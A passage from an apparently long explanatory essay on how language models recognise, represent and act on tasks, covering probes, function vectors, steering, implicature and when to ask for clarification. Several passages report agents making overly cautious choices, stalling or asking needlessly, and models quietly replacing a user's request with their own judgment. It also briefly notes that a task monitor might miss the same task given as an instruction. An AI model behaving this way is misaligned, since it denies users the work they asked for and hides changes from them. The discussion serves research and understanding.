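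The post's stronger objection is that people also memorise definitions they cannot use, and that the study has no human scores for comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples chosen to make the point. Some tasks also require more than knowing a concept. In one, the model must write a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a fixed number of outcomes in which neither player could gain without the other losing. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases.

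Mancoridis and colleagues also tried a stricter keystone, which required correct classifications as well as a correct definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions, but they had to answer ten more questions correctly to count as understanding a concept. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, a model will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

In another test, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them, sometimes with a deliberate error, and then graded the answers. They misgraded about 31%. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also fail to notice its own mistakes. That is doubtful, since some misgrading may be a slip rather than a misunderstanding. In their example, Claude was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather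 were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but then graded the answer as wrong, perhaps because it lost count of the generations.

### Similar gaps in later models

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Some 2026 studies have used different tests to measure related gaps in newer models. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), models chose the next step in cancer cases. In 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the correct step appeared in the reasoning but not in the final decision. These percentages are shares of all items, so they are not comparable with the potemkin rate.

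Mentioning the right step is also weaker than stating that it is right. Sometimes a model listed several treatments and then asked for more information. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but mainly because it committed to decisions more readily, and those decisions were often wrong.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) gives a clearer example, from agents playing poker. An agent might write that it should raise if its chance of winning is above 60%, estimate the chance at 79%, then call the hand "marginal" and decide not to raise. In about a third of the mismatches the researchers sorted, the agent had stated the correct rule and plausible numbers but chose a move that did not follow from them. Nearly all of these moves were too cautious. A second model showed a different mix of errors, so other models may not share this tendency.

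### The usual answer to an unusual request

When a model misuses a concept, it may lack a skill that the task requires. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) separated lack of skill from failure to follow instructions by giving models each question twice, once with a normal instruction to answer correctly and once with an unusual one. The unusual instruction was to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. A teacher writing a quiz might ask a model for incorrect options.

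They then looked only at questions that the model had answered correctly under the normal instruction, and counted how often it gave the same correct answer under the unusual one:

failure rate = P(original answer under the unusual instruction | correct under the normal instruction)

Qwen3.5-0.8B correctly answered about 70 of every 100 questions in a reading test. When told to answer incorrectly, it still chose the correct option for about 67 of those 70, a failure rate of 96%. This rate excludes the other 30 questions because a wrong answer there could come from a lack of ability rather than from following the instruction.

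Farajidizaji and Raina tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models on nine data sets, with three wordings of each instruction. These are the average results on three of the data sets:

| Model size (billions of weights) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (RACE-Middle): % correct, normal instruction | 70.2 | 81.1 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 95.0 |
| Reading: failure rate (%) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
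| Sentiment of short informal texts: % correct, normal instruction | 88.1 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Sentiment: failure rate (%) | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Arithmetic (MultiArith): failure rate (%) | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The sentiment results separate the two abilities best, because the larger models were hardly better at judging sentiment but much better at reversing the answer when asked. All five models were right about 90% of the time under the normal instruction. When asked to reverse the answer, the smallest model failed 96% of the time and the largest 3%.

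On the reading task, a model that picked one of the four options at random would fail 25% of the time. The 9-billion-weight model failed 25.1% of the time, so its average alone doesn't show that it was following the instruction. The 27-billion-weight model failed 4.2% of the time, far below chance.

The arithmetic results are weaker evidence. If the answer is 24 and the model should write 48, only 24 counts as a failure, so a model that tries to double the number and writes 50 gets the same credit as one that writes 48. The smallest model also solved only 8.7% of the 180 MultiArith problems under the normal instruction, so its failure rate is based on about 16 problems per wording. Farajidizaji and Raina describe the small models as competent at every task, but this is not true of arithmetic. The largest model solved 97% of the problems, yet it gave the undoubled answer more often than the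 9-billion-parameter model, so larger models did not always follow the instruction better.

The wording of the instruction also affected the failure rate. On financial news, the 9-billion-weight model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings.

The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first. For the reading and sentiment tasks, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the permitted answers as the first token. A model told to find the correct sentiment and then reverse it had to do both steps internally, and might do better if it could write them out. The researchers also didn't ask the models to restate the instruction, so the small models may have misread it, or they may have identified the request and still given the usual answer.

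### What a correct description is worth

A correct definition is strong evidence of understanding only if models that misuse a concept usually define it wrongly. In the potemkin tests, only about 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, but models made mistakes more than a quarter of the time when using the concepts. A correct definition therefore did little to predict which concepts a model would misuse. Definitions of the haiku are also common in training text, so a model may repeat one without being able to count syllables.

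If a model can work out the instruction from five new examples, that is better evidence that it has identified the task, but whether it can do the task needs a separate test.

A model may also fail to use a conclusion that it can state correctly. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave models records in which a source reported the opposite of every result. One prompt asked whether the source was honest, and another asked which of two new options would pay. Qwen models trusted the source's report about the new options more than 80% of the time, even on records where they had correctly said that the source was lying. The prompts were identical up to the question, so the second did not contain the model's verdict on the source, and including it might have helped.

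A correct rule can be useful even if the model that wrote it cannot apply it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that write a correct algorithm and then fail to follow it, which researchers call the *knowing-doing gap*. Running the algorithm in an ordinary program avoids this failure. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper, cites experiments by Qiu and colleagues that used such a program to separate the quality of a model's proposed rules from its skill in applying them. The paper argues that proposing a rule is an achievement in itself. But a program can apply a rule only if the rule is exact enough to run, and it is easier to write such a rule for sorting a list than for making a letter more formal.

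## What the model represents and what it acts on

InstructGPT could put every test sentence into the passive voice, yet it usually described the task as swapping the subject and the object. It must have had information about the task that its description left out. Researchers look for such information in the model's hidden state. Some train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to identify the task from that state. Others change the hidden state and check whether the output changes. If it does, that is better evidence than a probe's success that the model can use the information.

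### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for the part of a model that carries a task from the examples to the answer. They first averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the end of many prompts that demonstrated opposites. When they added this average to the hidden state for a new word, given without examples, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. They roughly doubled that figure by working with individual attention heads.

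1. Run the model on many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and average each head's output at the last token, where the model is about to answer. The countries differ between prompts, so the average should mostly keep what the prompts have in common.

   ā(head, task) = average of the head's output over the task's prompts

2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Nairobi. Run the model on the shuffled prompt as it is, then again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The head's score is the rise in the probability of the right answer, averaged over prompts and tasks.

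   score(head) = average of [P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head's output set to ā) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)]

3. Add up the averages of the highest-scoring heads. Todd and colleagues used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads. The sum is the task's *function vector*.

   v(task) = sum of ā(head, task) over the best heads

4. Add the function vector to the hidden state h at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers, and let the model finish.

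   h → h + v(task)

Suppose a model gives "Lima" a probability of 10% after a shuffled prompt, and 16% when one head's output is replaced. The head's score on that prompt is the difference, 0.06. The shuffled prompt still shows countries, cities and the format, so a head that raises the probability is probably supplying the relation between country and city.

These are the average results on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation into French:

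| % correct | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), shuffled examples | 52.3 | 96.5 |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), no examples | 8.2 | 83.8 |

Todd and colleagues counted only inputs that the model got right after ten correct examples, so the table shows how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

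The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed an unfinished sentence about what a word means, it wrote the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55.2% of the time with it. The sentence called for a definition, so the vector overrode the task the prompt suggested.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, reached a similar result by a simpler route. They gave a model some examples followed by a dummy input, such as "Plum →", and copied the hidden state at the arrow after a middle layer. They then gave the model only a new input, "Corn →", and overwrote the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the copy. If S is the set of examples, x′ the dummy input and x the new one, then

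θ = hidden state at the arrow after layer L, given S and x′

answer = f(x; θ)

where f is the model's processing of the new input, without access to the examples. This kept about 80 to 90% of the model's normal accuracy. With neither the examples nor the copied state, accuracy was only 10 to 20%.

In a further test, the prompt demonstrated one task and the copied state came from another. When the examples demonstrated picking the last item in a list and the copied state came from the task of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. It evidently relied more on the copied state than on the examples.

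### What the vector contains

Todd and colleagues used the logit lens to see which words their vectors made most probable. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the one for opposites gave words such as "negate". The vector for French gave meaningless fragments, although it made GPT-J translate. When they built a new vector for opposites to match only the original's 100 most probable words, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) likewise concludes that function vectors can steer a model in ways the logit lens doesn't reveal. A model could therefore hold enough information to do a task in a form that doesn't correspond directly to words.

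Some vectors can be combined. To get a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list", Todd and colleagues calculated

v(capital of last) = v(copy last) + v(capital of first) − v(copy first)

With this sum, GPT-J was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% after ten ordinary examples. When the task was to give the opposite of the last word, the same arithmetic led to only 7% correct answers, compared with 25% after ten examples.

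Even when a vector works, it doesn't show exactly which task the model identified. In one of Todd and colleagues' examples, the vector for capitals made GPT-J continue a sentence about the Netherlands with "Amsterdam" instead of tulips and windmills. Amsterdam is also the country's largest city, so the answer fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city." *Beyond Prediction* (2026) makes the general point that finding task information in a hidden state doesn't show which parts of a concept the model has recovered, or whether the examples were enough to determine the concept.

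Researchers also tested the method mostly on simple tasks with short answers. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors worked mainly when researchers took them from the colon just before an answer, and the researchers couldn't get them to work on Google's Gemma 3 models when the prompt had no examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations, which would make it less like an abstract rule than its name suggests.

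### Examples and instructions inside the model

If a model represented the instruction "Name the capital of Peru" and a list of countries with their capitals as the same task, the same attention heads should matter for both. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this on 50 datasets.

They had a large Llama model write instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for the scoring step they replaced it with text that didn't describe the task (unrelated strings of tokens, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks). The resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

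Davidson and colleagues then compared the 20 highest-scoring heads for examples with the 20 highest-scoring heads for instructions. Only 7 heads were on both lists in the Llama models with 3 billion weights, and only 4 in those with 8 billion. This overlap is small but larger than expected by chance, since the larger models have 1,024 heads and two random lists of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

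This is evidence against a single internal representation of a task that every kind of prompt activates in the same way. So a monitor built to detect a task from examples might miss the same task in an instruction. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which is consistent with their carrying different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from the larger size of the combined vector.

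Davidson and colleagues didn't find a common representation, but they acknowledge that their method could have missed one. Different heads could also pass on similar information.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions and examples have many task-related attention heads in common. The researchers found these heads by applying the logit lens to each head's output and looking for words that described the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head produced words for "cities" both when the prompt asked for Japan's capital in a sentence and when it listed other countries with their capitals. On average, examples and instructions shared 73% of such heads for a given task.

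The two results are compatible because the researchers selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues selected the 20 heads with the largest effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues counted any head whose ten most probable words included at least one task word in at least 10% of prompts of that kind. They then copied the heads' average outputs into prompts that gave only the input. This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task, so the shared heads are only part of the explanation.

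Yang and colleagues also looked at what happens when examples are ambiguous. In this prompt, the task is to name each product's maker:

```
Siri: Apple
Hwasong-6: North Korea
Bluesmobile:
```

One ambiguous prompt used as an example the Hwasong-6, a missile whose maker and country are both North Korea. When the prompt then gave the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, the model answered "America" instead of the car's maker, Dodge. Ambiguous prompts like this activated the heads for "maker" less strongly than clear prompts did, and the heads for "country" more strongly. When Yang and colleagues strengthened the heads for the right task in prompts that had failed, some answers became correct. In these cases the model could do the task, but the signal for it was too weak.

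### Recognition or criticism

Working out what someone hopes to hear is very different from naming a car's maker. Tests of implied meaning usually score only the reply, so they can't show whether a model missed the meaning or failed to act on it. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tried to separate these two failures in cases where people share something they have made, some wanting recognition and others criticism.

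Kwon wrote pairs of messages with identical endings, so that only the opening showed what the sender wanted. These two are invented in the same style:

```
I rarely show anyone my work, but this one makes me happy. So, this is the lamp. It switches on.

Don't spare my feelings, I need to know what's wrong. So, this is the lamp. It switches on.
```

There were 60 objects and eight wordings for each intent. Kwon took the hidden state h just before the model began its reply and trained a probe to estimate what the sender wanted:

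P(sender wants recognition | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, as it did in InstructGPT's reward model. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth, so it could not succeed by memorising phrases. Using the hidden state after layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-tuned model, the probe was right every time. A classifier that used only the words in the message was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

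A sender who asks for blunt comments has stated what they want, which makes the perfect score less surprising. A probe that only detected whether the sender had made a request would also have done well. Kwon therefore wrote a version in which one sender asked for celebration and the other for criticism. The probe was still right at least 90% of the time at its best layer in all four models tested.

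In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference. The object might be a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or part of a portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. Probes were right 87 to 95% of the time across six models, compared with 65% from the words alone. But the probes might have detected only that a birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio, so Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. Accuracy was 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, so the evidence that the probe detects unstated intent is much weaker for Llama.

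The replies were less reliable than the probe. When senders wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B respected this 65% of the time and offered unrequested feedback the rest of the time. Kwon counted these offers using a list of typical phrases. Three people, including Kwon, also judged 60 replies without knowing how the model had produced them, and their majority verdict agreed with the phrase list 88% of the time.

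### Strengthening the signal

Kwon then pushed the model's hidden state in the direction that the probe associated with recognition, a method called *steering*:

h → h + c × (average length of h) × w / (length of w)

The number c sets the strength of the push. At layer 30 of Qwen2.5-3B, the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition rose from 65% to 82% at c = 0.5 and to 98% at c = 1. At c = 1.5 the text became incoherent.

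| % of replies that respected a wish for recognition | Normal | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

The probe detected the stated intent perfectly in all six models, but only the first three showed a clear gap between the intent it detected and how they replied. Those three did respond to the intent in part, so Kwon's description of them as discarding it is too strong. Llama-3.1-8B gave feedback to 68% of the senders who wanted it and 43% of those who didn't.

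Steering also didn't make the models better at giving each sender what they wanted. When Kwon applied the same steering to messages that asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 68% to 42% in Llama and from about 80% to around 10% in the two smaller Qwen models. Steering made the models treat all senders as if they wanted recognition. A model that acted on its own reading of each message would have praised the senders who wanted recognition and criticised those who asked for criticism.

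Kwon argues that the push changes the represented intent and doesn't merely suppress feedback, because its direction is almost unrelated to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without. Kwon also counted how many of 24 replies from Qwen2.5-3B contained feedback when the model was pushed towards criticism and when it was pushed towards recognition. With the probe's direction, the two counts differed by 14. None of 48 random pushes of the same size produced as large a difference, but one reached 13.

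Most replies in these tests were about 40 tokens long. When Kwon allowed Qwen2.5-3B 100 tokens, the difference fell from 14 replies to 4, because the model often began with congratulations and then went back to offering feedback. A plain instruction about what the sender wanted worked nearly as well as steering, at 93%. A vague hint to consider what the person was looking for lowered the figure from 65% to 45%.

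Kwon, an independent researcher working alone, tested six models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 14 billion weights. Larger commercial models may not have this gap, but outside researchers can't run the same test on them without access to their hidden states. Kwon also tested a different intent, whether someone describing a difficulty wants support or a solution. Probes identified it correctly 71 to 86% of the time, but steering the models in the probe's direction worked no better than steering them in random directions.

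### What a probe can show

Decoding information from a model with a probe doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) distinguishes whether a probe can decode information from whether the model's output expresses it, whether changing it affects the output, and whether researchers can use it to control the output.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls information *inert* in a given context if it plays no causal part in the model's response. In the paper's test, unrelated words stood for the squares of a grid. Models read a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares, and their hidden states came to reflect the layout of the grid. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to a new word.

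The open models did badly, reaching about 40% at best on the smaller grid. When the prompt gave the coordinates of each word, some scored above 75%. These models could therefore learn the rule, but they struggled to combine it with the layout that their hidden states already reflected. Leading reasoning models did better by working through the task in writing, but they were still unreliable. These results support Kwon's distinction between representing something and acting on it. Lepori and colleagues also used a better control, because they tested whether the models could do the rest of the task.

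A probe that is right when the model is wrong doesn't show where the model went wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a simple counterexample, adapted here to Kwon's messages. Suppose a model always scores "offer feedback" at 0, and scores "congratulate" at −1 if the sender wants recognition and −2 if not. The model offers feedback every time because 0 is always the higher score. A probe could recover what the sender wanted in every case, but so could anyone who saw the two scores. The information reached the output and affected the scores, but not enough to change the reply.

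Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the final hidden state of Pythia-1.4B, a small base model, held information missing from the scores it gave to possible answers. Each prompt paired six names with tasks and then asked for one person's task. They trained one classifier on the hidden state and another on the scores. On 193 questions that the model got wrong, the hidden-state classifier was right 14% of the time and the score classifier 18%. They found no sign of extra information in the hidden state, but both classifiers had little training data and did poorly.

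The best direction for reading a concept may also be the wrong one for changing it. A barometer helps predict rain, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions in three instruction-tuned models. At one end of the range is the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, such as positive and negative reviews:

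Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

The others correct this difference for how much the hidden states vary within each class:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Σ describes that variation, I is the identity matrix, and a smaller λ means a stronger correction. For example, a hidden state might have only two numbers, with class averages that differ by 4 in the first and 1 in the second, and variances of 16 and 0.25. With λ = 0 and no correlation between the numbers, w is (4/16, 1/0.25), or (0.25, 4). The corrected direction puts almost all its weight on the second number, even though most of the difference between the classes is in the first.

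Sadeghi and Becker sized their pushes so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was either the simple difference or closer to it than the best direction for probing was. Kwon had found that the simple difference failed and the probe's direction worked, but Kwon also changed the layer and didn't test the two changes separately. The concepts differed too, since Kwon studied a sender's wishes and Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment. The results may not conflict, but they show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where and how to push.

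Comparing a model's answers with a probe's can also make the model seem worse at stating what it has identified than it is. *Structured but Silent* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify the abilities that each request called for. For 29.6% of 920 requests, a probe got all three labels right and the model's own answer did not. The reverse happened for only 3.6%. But the model saw four examples of the labelling scheme, while a probe is trained on labelled cases to fit the scheme, so some of the gap may come from the model not knowing how the researchers wanted the labels applied.

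A model may sometimes fail only because it gets the output format wrong. *ASA* (2026) describes agents that don't reliably call outside tools, such as a search engine, even though their hidden states show almost perfectly whether a request needs one. A tool call must be an exact string in a fixed format, so the model may have recognised the need but written the call incorrectly.

Strengthening an internal signal, known as steering, isn't always enough to change what a model does. *AmbiSteer* (2026) tested ways to get models to ask what the user meant by ambiguous questions about pictures. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL asked 3% of the time with steering alone, 44% with a written instruction alone, and 92% with both.

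## Incomplete requests: guessing, asking or overriding

Most requests come without examples and leave something out. A model can take the words literally, guess what is missing, ask the user, or substitute its own judgment for the user's. Asking may be appropriate when a question about a picture is ambiguous, but a model that asked about every gap would be tiresome to use.

### Four responses to one request

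Suppose the owner of a small firm, which has always paid its supplier within 30 days, types this:

```
Write an email telling our supplier that we will pay invoices in 60 days from now on.
```

The request doesn't mention invoices that the supplier has already sent.

| Response | What the model writes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the words literally | One sentence announcing payment in 60 days "from now on" | The supplier can't tell which invoices this covers |
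| Fill the gap | The same announcement, with a line saying that invoices already sent keep the 30-day limit | The owner may have meant every unpaid invoice |
| Ask | A question about the invoices already sent, and no email yet | The owner has to stop and answer, perhaps about something trivial |
| Substitute its own judgment | An email asking whether the supplier would agree to 60 days | The owner may send it without noticing that it no longer announces a decision |

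The last email might be the wisest choice of the four, since many suppliers would resent the announcement, but it isn't what the owner asked for.

Models can also combine these responses, for example by guessing a missing detail in the email and stating the guess underneath. Teitelman's DWIM package similarly printed each spelling correction as it made it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites earlier research in which chatbots also hedged or refused when a query left out too much.

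The best response depends on why the detail is missing. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and distinguished three kinds of missing detail. Sometimes any reasonable choice will satisfy the user, as with the email's greeting. Sometimes the user has an answer in mind but hasn't given it, which is probably true of the old invoices. Sometimes the user hasn't decided yet but would accept some versions and reject others. For example, the owner may not know how apologetic the email should sound until they see a draft.

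Asking the owner about the greeting would waste their time, but asking about the invoices would get a useful answer. "How apologetic should it be?" might not get one, and showing the owner two short drafts would probably help more than asking.

### "I wore gloves"

To fill a gap in a request well, a model has to work out what people mean beyond what they literally say. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and Biderman, 2022) tested this with short exchanges, such as the question "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply "I wore gloves". A listener who knows what gloves do and assumes the speaker is answering the question takes the reply to mean "no". Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an *implicature*.

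Every reply in the test meant either yes or no, so guessing would be right about half the time. Ruis and colleagues tested four categories of model, and three did little better than chance. The fourth, which did better, consisted of models whose instruction tuning gave each training example its own instruction, as InstructGPT's did, instead of using one instruction for a whole data set. This variety may have given the models more practice at working out what a particular person wanted.

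That result is for models from 2022. *Implicature in Interaction* (October 2025) reported that some leading models came close to human performance on selected implicature tests, while smaller ones still often took words literally. Its own experiments used indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance or action, and remarks that express a feeling. Larger models agreed more closely with people about what was meant. People also rated replies as more relevant and of higher quality when the prompt drew the model's attention to implied meaning. Similarly, Gemini planned better for the household robot once researchers told it to look for a preference.

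### When a builder should stop guessing

An implied meaning can be wrong even if every word was true. The speaker could add "but they tore", which cancels the implied "no" without contradicting what they said. Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) used this property in *When Contextual Inference Fails* to test whether models stop inferring and ask when they should.

The test, Build What I Mean, is a game in which a model places coloured blocks on a grid by writing coordinates. A typical instruction is to stack three green blocks and then build "a yellow stack" beside them. It doesn't give the height of the yellow stack, but most people would make it three blocks high to match the green one. Other instructions give the number of blocks but not the colour.

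Two speakers give the instructions. Pragmatic Pia leaves out a detail only when the usual inference is correct. Literal Lisa leaves out details just as often, but the usual inference is correct in only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gives eight complete instructions, which are always reliable. After each structure, the model learns what the speaker wanted, so it can work out which speaker to trust.

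A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The model may ask one question per structure, which costs 5 points and always gets a correct answer. If p is the chance that a guess is right, then on average

points from guessing = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points from asking = 10 − 5 = 5

Asking is better when 20p − 10 is less than 5, or when p is below 75%. With Pia, p is 100%, so the model should guess. With Lisa, p is about 33%, so guessing loses more than three points on average and the model should ask.

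The same reasoning applies outside the game. If a correct result is worth G, a wrong one costs L and a question costs c, asking is better when

p < 1 − c / (G + L)

Suppose a good email to the supplier is worth 10 points to the owner, a bad one loses 90, and having to answer a question loses 1. The model should ask unless it is at least 99% sure. A user can reject a bad birthday rhyme at a glance, so the loss L is close to zero and the model can guess when it is much less sure.

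Bila and colleagues ran two versions of the game. In the first, models could not ask questions but rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. In the second, they could ask questions. The last row of this table is calculated from the published averages.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the usual inference with Pia (%) | 98 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Made the usual inference with Lisa (%) | 79 | 70 | 92.4 |
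| How much lower confidence was with Lisa (4-point scale) | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Questions to Pia, out of 20 instructions | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa, out of 20 instructions | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Structures built correctly (%) | 73.1 | 85.6 | 89.4 |
| Approximate final score | 184 | 166 | 225 |

All three models could fill gaps from context without being shown how, but they had much more trouble deciding when to ask. GPT-5.1's confidence fell the most with Lisa, which suggests it detected the problem, but it never asked her anything. Gemini asked about nearly every incomplete instruction from either speaker, so it lost points by asking Pia for details it could have inferred. Gemini built more structures correctly than GPT-5.1 but ended with fewer points.

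A builder who knew the speakers from the start and made no mistakes would score 340 by asking Lisa about every gap and Pia about none. One who never asked and always made the usual inference would score 240, more than any of the three models scored. The models lost points to other errors as well as to poor decisions about asking. Even with its questions answered, Gemini got about six structures in 40 wrong.

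The gap between confidence and action is a little less certain than the table suggests, because the ratings and the questions come from separate games. Asking a model to rate its confidence may lead it to consider a doubt it would otherwise have ignored. When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the speakers, all three wrote that Pia was easier to follow, but they attributed this to Lisa leaving out more information. The speakers actually differed in how often the usual inference failed.

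People were somewhat better than the models at telling the speakers apart. Half of the participants asked at least one question, and this group questioned Lisa on 37.1% of her instructions and Pia on 27.5% of hers. They got no answers and no points for asking, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the models'.

The penalty for asking a question clearly affected how often the models asked. In a pilot with no penalty, they asked about almost every incomplete instruction. Real conversations have no stated penalty, so a model has to estimate how much an interruption will annoy the user.

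*SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of coding assistants in long conversations, includes a case where asking seems worth the interruption. A developer wanted a program to record whether a customer's plan belonged to the latest generation, and suggested checking whether the plan's name contained "2022". Claude Opus 5 replied that this check didn't match the stated aim, and asked whether the developer really wanted it or would prefer an explicit list. It also asked whether certain plans from 2023 should count as old. Following the suggestion literally could have mislabelled those plans without causing an error. But the conversation ended there, with no change to the code.

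### Requirements nobody writes down

In the block game, a missing colour or number is easy to spot, but the author of a longer prompt may not realise that anything is missing. For example, a company setting up a customer service chatbot might specify the chatbot's tone and the company's opening hours but never tell it not to recommend a competitor.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met requirements that the prompt left out 41.1% of the time. This guesswork is useful, but a developer who relied on it would be disappointed more often than not.

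The correct guesses were also fragile. When developers changed the model or reworded the prompt, performance on a requirement was twice as likely to get worse if the prompt had left that requirement out, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Unlike a requirement stated in the prompt, one that the old model happened to infer may be lost when the developer switches models. The developer might not notice, having never written the requirement down or tested for it.

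Yang and colleagues found that stating every requirement in the prompt didn't consistently help. Requirements can conflict, and models don't follow long lists of them reliably, since even a small chance of missing each one adds up. Standard programs for improving prompts automatically made little difference. Yang and colleagues' own method, which considers the requirements when it rewrites the prompt, raised performance by 4.8% on average. They also recommend that developers look for unstated requirements and keep testing for them after release.

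This weakens the common advice to be as specific as possible. Adding a requirement is worthwhile if the model would otherwise miss it, or if missing it would cause serious problems. Specifying what the model already does gives some protection in case the next update changes that behavior, but it also gives the model another instruction to follow.

### How developers set the balance

Companies that train models decide how far a model should go beyond the user's words, and OpenAI's advice to developers shows that this has changed between models. Its 2025 guide to GPT-4.1 described the model as following instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred more freely what users meant. Prompts that relied on the older models' guesses could therefore stop working.

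OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* reported less drift from the user's intent and advised that the model would handle ambiguity better if the prompt specified when to ask for clarification. OpenAI again described GPT-5.5 as reading prompts in a "literal and thorough" way, and presented this as an advantage for products that need detailed instructions. But OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 could better infer the user's underlying goal and how much work they wanted, so developers often didn't need to prescribe each step. It still advised them to specify firm limits, when the model needs approval, and any important ambiguity it should ask about.

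OpenAI says in its guide that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result. It acknowledges that the model can stop when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. In the terms of the block game, OpenAI changed the model's threshold for asking, and some users would prefer that it ask less often.

OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (October 2026) advised developers to give the model a clear assignment and define the output they need. OpenAI's Eric Provencher said that models now understand nuance and ambiguity so much better that overly specific guidance can hurt results where it used to help (*OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family*, 2026). In its November guidance for GPT-6.2, OpenAI warned that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear (Southern, *OpenAI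 Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, 2026).

These are a company's descriptions of its own products, written to help customers adjust their prompts. They show that a prompt tuned for one model can be too vague or too detailed for the next, but they don't measure how often each model guesses correctly.

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general principles for their models' behaviour. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its wording. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and their right to make their own decisions. Anthropic also described it as a form of dishonesty to present a watered-down answer as a full one. Claude may decline part of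 a task, but it has to be open about doing so.

### Changing the request without saying so

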